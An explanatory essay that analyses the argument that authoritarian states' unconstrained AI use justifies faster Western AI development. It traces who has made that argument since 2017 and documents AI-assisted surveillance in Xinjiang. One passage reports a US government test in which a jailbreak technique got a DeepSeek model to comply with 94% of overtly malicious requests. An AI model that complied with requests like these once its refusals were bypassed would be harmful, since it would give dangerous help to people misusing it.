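# The claim that authoritarian states will use AI without human-rights limits, and its use as a reason for faster AI development in the West

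## The argument and its premises

A common argument in AI policy is that authoritarian states will use AI without regard for human rights, that this makes them stronger and more dangerous, and that democracies must therefore develop AI faster. An authoritarian state here is one where no free election can remove the rulers and no independent court or press can check them. China, Russia and Iran all qualify, but China gets most of the attention because it is the only such state with companies near the front of the field.

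US politicians of both parties, defence officials and AI executives have made versions of this argument. One of the clearest is in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, which competes with the Chinese companies the paper discusses. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, which has limited their reach, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. The paper's main example is Xinjiang, the region of western China where state security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance. Anthropic also warns that a government controlling a model with a new capability, such as targeting or finding software flaws, could put it to military use within weeks. It concludes that democracies must stay ahead, and that the United States and its allies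 could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now.

### Models, chips and the size of the lead

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Building them takes compute, which is the computing power used to train a model and then run it for users. Most of it comes from specialised chips, and American companies develop the best of these. Export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad, cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Washington has recently tightened its limits. According to The Standard's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say*, Chinese companies' access to large amounts of US computing power in overseas data centres has required a licence since 19 November 2026. US companies also want to stop Chinese developers from using distillation, which means training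 a model on the answers of a more capable one.

The strongest models in late 2026 are American, but estimates of China's lag vary with who measures it and what they measure. Stanford University's AI Index said in April that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top US model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. A month later CAISI, a US government testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that finding alongside an independent index on which the gap held steady. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for open-weight models, which developers publish so that others can run and alter them, according to NDTV's *Chinese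 AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills alone. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the overall gap might reach nine months.

These figures are more consistent than they seem, because a percentage difference in a test score and a delay in months are different quantities, and a small difference in score can take a long time to close. By the estimates in months, the United States leads by four to nine months, so the argument is currently about keeping or widening a lead. People who say the West is losing the race are expressing a fear or using a measure other than the capability of the best models.

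### The five premises

In standard form the argument looks like this:

1. *Deployment premise.* Authoritarian states use, and will use, AI without rights limits, meaning enforceable rules that protect persons from the state or from companies.
2. *Advantage premise.* The lack of rights limits makes those states stronger, in AI itself, in control at home or in war.
3. *Danger premise.* An authoritarian lead in AI would gravely harm people outside those states.
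4. *Remedy premise.* Faster AI development in democracies would prevent that harm.
5. *Cost premise.* What faster development costs in safety and rights is worth paying.

Therefore democracies should accelerate: they should speed up the development or deployment of AI, by spending, lighter rules or quicker military adoption.

Each premise needs different evidence, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating evidence for one as proof of another. The deployment premise covers both what states do now and what they will do later. Procurement notices, police databases, statutes and testimony can establish current practice. Predictions about how a government will use a system that nobody has built yet rest on inference from its past conduct and the checks on it.

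Testing the advantage premise requires comparisons, because a state can be abusive and gain nothing by it. Researchers would need to know whether companies that work for the police innovate more than companies that don't, whether surveillance prevents unrest or merely costs money, and whether armies with looser rules win more often. Anthropic relies on this premise less than one might expect. It says Chinese models stay close to American ones because of talent, distillation and chips obtained through loopholes, none of which has anything to do with rights. In its account, the missing rights limits mostly explain why a Chinese lead would be dangerous rather than why one might come about. This makes the argument harder to refute, because even if repression does nothing for AI research, China could take the lead for other reasons.

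The danger premise is about harm to people outside China, so evidence about Xinjiang is not enough to support it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes this point against Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. The essay argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. That is logically correct, but it leaves open whether China's conduct abroad shows a threat. Anthropic alleges that China has hacked foreign companies and governments and sold surveillance technology to other autocrats. Even if the allegations are true, a defender of the premise still needs to answer the questions Bauschard (2026) raises in *The Race to What?* about which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal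 advantage in models becomes military domination.

The remedy premise is a causal claim about speed, best tested against the history of technological leads. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that knowledge about AI leaks so fast that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its rivals. Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, released in September 2024; DeepSeek released a model of the same type four months later. They also concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. The premise therefore depends largely on whether AI resembles software that anyone can imitate or an industry that takes decades and a great deal of capital to copy.

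Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has given the bluntest statement of the premise that faster development is worth its risks. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend.) Researchers can gather evidence on how much testing companies skip under pressure or how often models fail to follow their instructions. But two people with the same evidence could still disagree about how bad an accident, a lost war and a loss of liberty would be relative to one another.

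### What "without constraints" can mean

Complaints that China builds AI "without constraints" conflate three kinds of rules: rights limits, regime controls and safety rules. Rights limits include the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and binds the police whatever software they use. Regime controls are rules on AI that protect the rulers. The standard example is China's censorship of what its AI platforms may tell people. Turkel, in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, an opinion piece for the Hudson Institute think tank, contrasts this censorship with the legal challenge and independent oversight that American developers face. Safety rules guard against accidents and misuse, no matter who governs. For example, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants Congress to require frontier developers to assess their models' risks.

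A country can have many constraints of one kind on AI and few of another. Even if the deployment premise is entirely correct, China constrains its AI developers in other ways, including through censorship that American developers do not face. Weak human-rights protections also do not imply weak safety practices, or the reverse. For example, a model that refuses every request for a nerve-agent recipe can still be used to sort footage from police cameras.

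The central charge in Anthropic's own paper is repression, but its case against Chinese labs also draws on their safety record. It reports that only 3 of the top 13 Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test that used a common trick for getting round refusals, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. These findings are serious, but they concern safety and would be just as serious if China were a democracy.

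The ambiguity becomes a serious problem when the argument is used to set policy. If China does gain something from having no effective privacy law, an American government that responds by dropping safety tests gives up protection against a different danger and leaves China's supposed advantage unchanged. Anyone who reasons from "they have no limits" to "we should have fewer rules" needs to specify which limits and which rules they mean.

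Using AI without limits also differs from developing better AI. Anthropic treats the race for the most capable models ("intelligence") and adoption at home as separate fronts of the competition. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, draws a similar line between the inputs to AI progress, such as data, talent and electricity, and its outputs, such as commercial use. A police force can run facial recognition on every street with models far behind the frontier. Surveillance might help develop better AI if it supplied useful training data, though Qian doubts that it does so for frontier models.

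This complicates the remedy premise, because an American lead at the frontier does not stop the camera surveillance already operating in Xinjiang. Anthropic would answer that frontier models will make such repression cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated, so keeping them from the Chinese state does some good. That may be true, but a two-year lead postpones that repression by two years, and the lead's value to people in Xinjiang depends on something else changing in the meantime.

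### Three conclusions from the same fear

Acceleration is only one of the policies people derive from the first three premises. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued for it in July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached the top of a coding leaderboard. NDTV reported that he took the result to show that the United States must not slow down through excessive regulation.

A different conclusion is that the West should deny its rivals the means to develop AI. Anthropic mostly argues for this in its paper, calling for tighter export controls, action against distillation and the promotion of American AI abroad. It wants democracies to adopt AI faster but does not ask them to loosen safety rules. It warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. The case for denial needs its own remedy premise,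 that withholding chips keeps a rival behind. Denial also means lost sales and worse relations with Beijing, but it does not require a country to give up any protection at home.

The remaining option is to keep a lead and use it to slow down safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. This would start with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among democracies and finally, if possible, with authoritarian governments. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, observed that President Trump has much the same worry about China but concludes that the United States must not slow down at all.

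Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them, so a lead of eight months allows a delay of at most eight months. Yet he also writes that the benefit would come from gaining "even an extra year or two" for safety work, and no recent estimate puts the US lead as high as a year. Either China has to slow down too or the lead has to grow, and the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's paper are about what the plan requires. This is presumably why Amodei combines the slowdown with restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and with protection against model theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also described. Qian's concern is that the slowdown will never start if the lead is never considered large enough. On a trip to Washington she asked how far ahead would be far enough,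 and nobody had a clear answer.

It should already be plain that someone can accept the deployment, advantage and danger premises and still reject acceleration. Amodei does: he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and wants to slow down. The reason can be put in a line of arithmetic. Let *H* be the harm that an authoritarian lead would do, and *p* the amount by which acceleration lowers the probability of that harm. Let *C* be the harm of a catastrophe caused by AI itself, *q* the amount by which acceleration makes one more likely, and *R* the cost in rights at home. Acceleration is worth it only if

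*pH* > *qC* + *R*.

The first three premises can make *H* as large as you like, and they may show that an authoritarian lead is a real possibility, but they don't establish the size of *p* or *q*. The value of *p* is small if rivals copy each advance within months, and *q* is large if haste makes people more likely to lose control of AI systems. Those values have to come from the remedy and cost premises, which are the ones advocates of acceleration most often don't argue for.

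In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The case rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon; that whoever alone controls it could dominate everyone else; that it matters enormously who this is, since an authoritarian winner might spread human-rights abuses and entrench totalitarian control; and that some rival is racing or likely to. They grant all four for the sake of argument and still reject racing. Aligning AGI would prevent a takeover by a system with the wrong goals, but it would not prevent people from misusing an obedient system, or stop the side that is about to lose from launching a preventive war. A developer who moves twice as fast also has half the time at each level of capability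 to do the safety research that the next level requires.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave one case undecided, in which a rival is certain to race whatever others do. Most of the danger would then exist anyway, and racing might add little to it. They think this case is unrealistic, because no rival is certain to race and racing oneself makes a rival more likely to race. A year later, writing with Matthew Rendall, they argue that China does not yet appear set on a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that the United States might lose a race it had helped to start (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A determined advocate of acceleration will say that China is already committed to racing, whatever the United States does. The first three premises do not include this factual claim about China's intentions.

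*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also disputes the premise that faster Western development is a remedy. It argues that even an American victory would be unlikely to preserve liberal democracy, because a system strong enough to give one state a decisive military advantage over others would also change the balance of power inside that state. It also expects that a government racing to build such a system would do so in secret and without public input.

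## Who has used the argument, and for which policies

### From China's 2017 plan to the security commission

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to the journalist Liu's Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored piece in The Atlantic that described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. The same year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that Altman's warning was a sales pitch.

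These warnings had little to do with human rights. Altman wanted money, and a government can set out to lead an industry without revealing anything about how it will treat its citizens.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, brought rights into the argument in April 2018, when he testified to the Senate because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch, who had just warned against overregulation, asked him which new laws would help. According to the transcript published by the US Congress, Zuckerberg recommended that companies explain plainly how they use data and give users full control over what they post. He also said that companies should obtain "special consent" for face recognition, but that Americans must still be able to innovate in it, "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who work under different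 rules.

Zuckerberg's remark is an example of the advantage premise, since it implies that a rule limiting how companies use people's faces handicaps the country that has it. Critics have since quoted the remark as an attack on consent requirements, which is a harsher reading than the transcript supports. Zuckerberg endorsed consent in the same sentence, and a few minutes later told Senator Maria Cantwell that Facebook would introduce the European Union's consent controls for face recognition around the world, whatever Congress decided. He never told Hatch how strict a rule would have to be before it did damage, and he offered no evidence that Chinese companies had gained from weaker rules.

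His notes for the hearing, which a press photographer captured, applied the same comparison to breaking up Facebook. If anyone proposed it, he was ready to reply that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large technology companies, has collected many later examples. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, said that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies. In 2021 CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the national-security dangers of several antitrust bills, and twelve former defence and intelligence officials followed with a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or otherwise linked to big technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce argued against a federal privacy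 bill by citing the "global race with China".

AI Now replies that the comparison gets China wrong. The Chinese government was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and expanding its data-protection law while American lobbyists were saying it would never restrain its own tech giants. Chinese citizens were also objecting to face recognition in housing estates and public places. AI Now accepts that the Chinese state's surveillance is well documented and does not vouch for how well the new laws work. But Zuckerberg and the Chamber were talking about limits on companies, which China was already imposing.

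The US government made its own version of the argument through the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Although Liu describes the commission as stacked with industry insiders, it also called the concentration of AI in a few large companies a threat to American competitiveness. AI Now found that this concern had little effect on the proposals that followed. When the commission closed in October 2021, its leaders pursued the same aims through a privately funded body, the Special Competitive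 Studies Project, which favoured "non-regulatory approaches" to governing AI.

Companies that sell to the military wanted larger budgets. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Wang's figure is hard to reconcile with a 2026 statement by Anthropic, which also supported an American lead but wrote that American labs have a "colossal capital advantage" and Chinese labs lack the revenue to compete. The two statements come from different years and may count different money, but they would give legislators very different ideas of the danger.

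### Artificial general intelligence and containment

The word "authoritarian" became central a little later. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, experts who had worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI came to worry about China in particular. They feared that China might abuse the technology, and that it might gain unspecified strategic advantages if it reached AGI first. The resulting policy was to deny China access to the technology, beginning with the chip controls of October 2022. Liu, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the work on those controls to a small circle of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and then worked at Schmidt's commission.

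After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three further ideas spread among officials. They were that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would hold a lasting advantage. Together these ideas make the danger premise much stronger, because if the first country to build AGI dominates the rest for good, even a small lead for an authoritarian state would be a catastrophe. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation its reporters had held with President Biden's senior staff "came back to China".

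Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument to a wide audience in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now reported to manage more than $1.5 billion.

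Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from RAND, a research organisation. A coalition of allied countries would scale up its AI quickly while keeping key chips from its rivals. It would then offer authoritarian states a choice between moving towards liberal democracy, with a share in the economic benefits of AI, and facing a coalition with a superior, AI-enhanced military.

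Unlike most versions of the argument, the entente strategy specifies the purpose of a lead in AI. But the plan depends on rulers agreeing to give up power in exchange for growth, and it includes threats against those who refuse. Reading the essay would give the Chinese government a reason to build its own AI faster.

At about the same time, speakers in Congress used China as a different kind of warning. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, identifies a strain of "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. One speaker at the hearings cautioned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Another complained that Beijing insists on AI that reinforces the core values of the Communist Party. Zuckerberg had wanted room to innovate because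 China had too few rules, but others now gave China's excess of rules as the reason. It is suspicious that opposite descriptions of China led to the same advice, even though both can be true, since China's rules protect its rulers better than they protect its people.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the older version of the argument in 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. The firm paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Because the bill set safety rules rather than human-rights limits, even proof that China benefits from ignoring human rights would not have been a reason to oppose it.

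### From containment to deregulation

Wang attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, on the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

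Vice President JD Vance gave the new policy its human-rights wording. At the AI summit in Paris that February, he spoke against heavy regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him warning that authoritarian regimes use AI to "strengthen their military, intelligence, and surveillance capabilities" and advising European allies not to partner with them. The summit also produced a declaration committing its signatories to safe and trustworthy AI and the protection of human rights. PBS reported that China signed it and the United States did not. China could sign without changing its conduct, so its signature is poor evidence of how its police behave. But the United States declined to sign a text on human rights while warning about authoritarian AI, which makes it harder to believe that its policy was about rights.

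Vance's most quoted line came in May 2025. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* reported that he called AI development an "arms race" and said that if America paused over safety concerns, it might find itself "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (PRC is the People's Republic of China). The remark leaves out several steps between a pause and that outcome. The pause would have to last longer than the American lead, China would have to keep going, and the resulting Chinese lead would have to give Beijing control over how Americans live. Vance was also arguing only against a pause, which one can reject while still accepting testing, liability or disclosure.

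OpenAI used the argument for more policies than anyone else. When the White House asked for comments on its planned AI strategy, the company contrasted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with the Chinese Communist Party's authoritarian AI. Liu counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, at least one in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, have government agencies adopt more AI and loosen copyright limits on training data. The copyright request fits poorly with democratic principles, because copyright is one of the rights that authors in a democracy can enforce against a powerful company.

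The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The opening sentence, which Arbel and Tokson quote, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan gives setting global standards and "broad economic and military benefits" as reasons to win. It called for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up permits for infrastructure, discouraging state laws on AI and buying more AI for the government, above all for the Pentagon. Its stated goal of American dominance does not depend on China being authoritarian.

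The argument had support in both parties. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wanted to "outrace" China in innovation and avoid burdening developers with European-style rules, while Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind everywhere. Lobbyists cited the race with China to support a moratorium on state AI laws, and Meta funded a group that ran advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge. In August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

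The new administration, however, reversed the old reasoning on chips. Several of its officials doubted that AGI was near, and if it isn't, there is less reason to cut off China's supply. To Sacks, winning meant the world running on American technology, and he thought it better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

In May 2026, Trump gave America's lead over China as a reason for not signing an order that would have set up a review of the most powerful AI models before their release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the review would have been voluntary and that the draft expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. Sacks, who had left his post by then, phoned Trump on the morning of the ceremony. He reportedly said that the system could turn into licensing, slow American developers and hand China the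 lead. The White House called off the signing about three hours before it was due to start. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that (Fortune, 2026).

Zuckerberg in 2018 and Wang in his 2025 letter had both warned of falling behind. Trump now reached their conclusion, that rules should be lighter, from the opposite fact of a lead. If both a deficit and a lead justify lighter rules, the argument doesn't depend on the size of the gap. It must depend on some other belief, such as that regulation always slows development more than its benefits justify. That belief may be correct, but it needs its own evidence. The argument's influence was also limited. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's own movement had just asked him for mandatory tests, and on 2 June the White House released a version of the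 order after all.

### The speakers' motives

Much of this history comes from *When the Chips are Down* (2026), a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim on which Liu based the Transformer article. The material includes advertisements, industry white papers, testimony to Congress and company submissions. Liu's account covers the reaction to the 2017 plan, then containment under Biden and the reversal under Trump. *When the Chips are Down* finds that the technology industry used the story of a race with China to advance a sweeping agenda that included export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

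Under Biden, those promoting the argument included Schmidt, Anthropic, RAND and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under Trump, they were people connected to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel, and several took government jobs. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

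A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the strong form of the race story is promoted almost exclusively by people in the West, many of whom profit from it, and that the real race to AGI is between American companies. If so, each company actually fears the others, and China serves as a patriotic reason to let them all go faster.

The history of who invoked China shows that many people who made the argument stood to gain from its acceptance. It cannot show that they invented it, and Liu allows that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* attributes the story to state actors and policy pundits. The chronology gives this some support, since Congress created Schmidt's commission and officials wrote the chip controls. The history also omits the most useful comparison, with officials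 and experts who reached the same view but had nothing to gain.

People who stand to gain from a claim may still be right, but their interest should affect how far we take the claim on trust. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. A speaker's interest matters most when others can't easily check the claim. When Altman told officials about a secret Chinese project, they had to rely on his word or find out for themselves, and his interest was a good reason to find out. Anthropic's commercial interest hardly matters when it cites a government test of a DeepSeek model, because anyone can look up the test.

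The argument has also led to chip export controls, which much of the technology industry lobbies against, so it does not serve only to enrich that industry. In 2025 the AI Now Institute itself called the arms race a "double-edged sword" for the industry, because the controls close off a huge market and had left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed tightening them.

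Anthropic may still be acting out of self-interest. It buys chips and doesn't sell them, so the controls it wants would slow its Chinese competitors at Nvidia's expense. A crackdown on distillation would protect its models from imitation, and a campaign to export American AI would bring it customers. Amodei's more recent proposals are better evidence of sincerity. He has asked for compulsory risk assessments and slower development, which would cost his own company money, though a large developer can bear the expense more easily than a small one.

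Nvidia and Anthropic each say that the chip policy they favor is the way to beat China. They can't both be right, and both have a financial reason for their view, so comparing their motives doesn't help in choosing between them.

A sincere argument can also be wrong. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of never questioning its beliefs about China and being unwilling to consider contrary evidence, rather than of greed. On this account, Anthropic would keep making the same claims even if they cost it money.

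The critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist, and Hashim, one of the study's four authors, edits Transformer. The foundation might welcome an attack on racing because of its concerns, but it also funded CSET and RAND, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Liu's criticism of the thinking behind the Biden controls therefore applies to organisations close to the funder, which makes this part of the article more credible, by the same reasoning that applies to Amodei.

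Evidence about China is a better test of the story than anyone's finances. Liu points out that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of Beijing's AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and it has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious national push for AGI would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba do say they are pursuing AGI, but with far less money. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

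This is strong evidence against the claim that the Chinese state is sprinting towards AGI, at least as of early 2026, but much weaker evidence against the claim that China is a dangerous competitor. Anthropic cites the same AI+ Initiative as evidence that Beijing gives high priority to building advanced AI into its economy and state apparatus. Anthropic uses the word "race" but warns that it can wrongly suggest a finish line, so its case does not depend on China sprinting towards one. The plan never mentions superintelligence, but we can infer little from that about what the police will do with ordinary AI.

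## How authoritarian states use AI on their own populations

Chinese police use of ordinary AI is partly documented, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. A research plan shows what an institution hopes to build. A tender shows that a police bureau had a budget and wanted a product, though the product may never have worked. Leaked files, tests and testimony can show a system in use. Evidence of harm to identifiable people is the rarest, and most of it comes from one region.

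### Xinjiang

In late 2016 the Chinese government began a campaign of mass detention and surveillance against the 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims of Xinjiang. One of its main tools was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police data system supplied by a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor. Officials used it through a phone app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. Human Rights Watch's 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, reconstructs how the system worked.

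The platform collected data from cameras, some with facial recognition, from checkpoints, and from devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones. It also tracked people's phones, ID cards and cars, and their use of electricity and petrol stations. Officials gathered other details, such as height, blood type and religious status, on home visits and in the street, and entered them into the app.

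The platform then flagged behavior that differed from what its designers had defined as normal. It flagged people for using a phone registered to someone else, consuming too much electricity, leaving their home area without permission or staying abroad too long. The app listed 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Some people were flagged only because a relative had a new phone number or links abroad. In each case the platform sent an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. The officer questioned the person or their family, sometimes searched a phone, and reported whether the person seemed suspicious. Officials considered the results alongside other information and decided whom to detain.

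It is unclear how much of this was AI. Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as ordering an investigation when a car's driver was not its registered owner. Human Rights Watch had no password and never saw the central system, so it could not tell whether machine learning helped choose suspects. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who authenticated leaked documents about the platform, nonetheless described it as substituting AI for human judgement. The facial recognition in the cameras was AI, but choosing suspects may have required only a database.

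A leaked police bulletin from June 2017 is the best evidence of what could happen to people the platform flagged. In about a week, the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which published the bulletin, reported that officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested 706. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, officials put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and were temporarily unable to deal with 5,508. Excluding those 5,508, about 87% of the people flagged were interned or arrested. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication". Its London embassy said that the centres gave vocational training and that Xinjiang had seen no terrorist incident for three years.

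Another leak, a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture from around late 2018, shows what could get a person flagged. Radio Free Asia gave it to Human Rights Watch, whose *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes some of the entries. The platform had flagged a "Ms. T" for links to "sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister. Officials had detained one man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and another for not paying rent on his land. They gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the people listed, and even in those cases they alleged no act of violence. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives, which is some evidence that the list is genuine.

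None of this proves that the software caused the detentions. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that arrest quotas had led colleagues to pick people up at random, including drunkards and street fighters, and accuse them of extremism. The official said that exhausted staff later stopped checking properly and just asked leading questions and filled in the form. A government determined to fill its camps could have used paper files to find people, but the platform gave officials a steady supply of names and a reason to record for each one.

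The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention took place in Xinjiang's camps from at least 2017 to 2019. It also described "key elements of a consistent pattern of invasive electronic surveillance". Its findings on detention drew on its own interviews with 26 former detainees, but its account of the technology relied heavily on the leaked files and on Human Rights Watch's work, so that account isn't an independent examination of the software.

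China says the camps have closed and all the trainees have graduated. OHCHR could not confirm this and noted that the legal framework for the camps was still in place. It also saw a shift towards formal imprisonment. Xinjiang's courts gave 86,655 people sentences of five years or more in 2017, about ten times as many as the year before. Much less is known about the platform since then. In January 2020 the company behind it was due to build a similar system for about 281 million yuan in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live. Human Rights Watch found the procurement document but could not learn how the police there use the system.

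China has rules against much of this. Article 37 of its constitution requires a prosecutor or a court to approve every arrest, and Human Rights Watch thinks that many, perhaps all, of the surveillance practices it described break Chinese law. But officials in Xinjiang decided on their own whom to detain, and the detainees had no lawyer and no trial where they could object. The claim that authoritarian states will use AI without human-rights limits is about enforceable limits, so it can be true of a country with good rules if nobody can enforce them against the police.

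### Police, courts and prisons

Most of the detailed evidence from Xinjiang predates ChatGPT. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) covers newer systems and the rest of China. The researchers wrote it for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that advises the Australian government. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian rule and plainly has a view of the Chinese government, paid for the work. The researchers do not necessarily favour faster AI development, and in The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), ASPI's summary of the findings, they urge democracies to resist AI companies that demand light regulation.

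Their material on the justice system comes mostly from Chinese police announcements, state media, procurement documents and official social-media posts. They warn that officials and vendors have a motive to exaggerate, that some of the capabilities may be marketing or propaganda, and that they did not examine the claims in detail. This matters most for the procurement documents, because a tender doesn't show that the supplier delivered the system or that anyone used it as described.

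The "City Brain" of Pudong, a district of Shanghai, shows how hard it can be to separate city management from political control. It combines data on emergency calls, waste disposal and park visitors with video from at least 290,000 cameras, by a 2021 count. A 2023 procurement document for one town in the district included a request for software that would spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered, without specifying which crowds. The same system could help get an ambulance through traffic or stop a protest before it starts, and the document doesn't show which use matters more to the people who run it.

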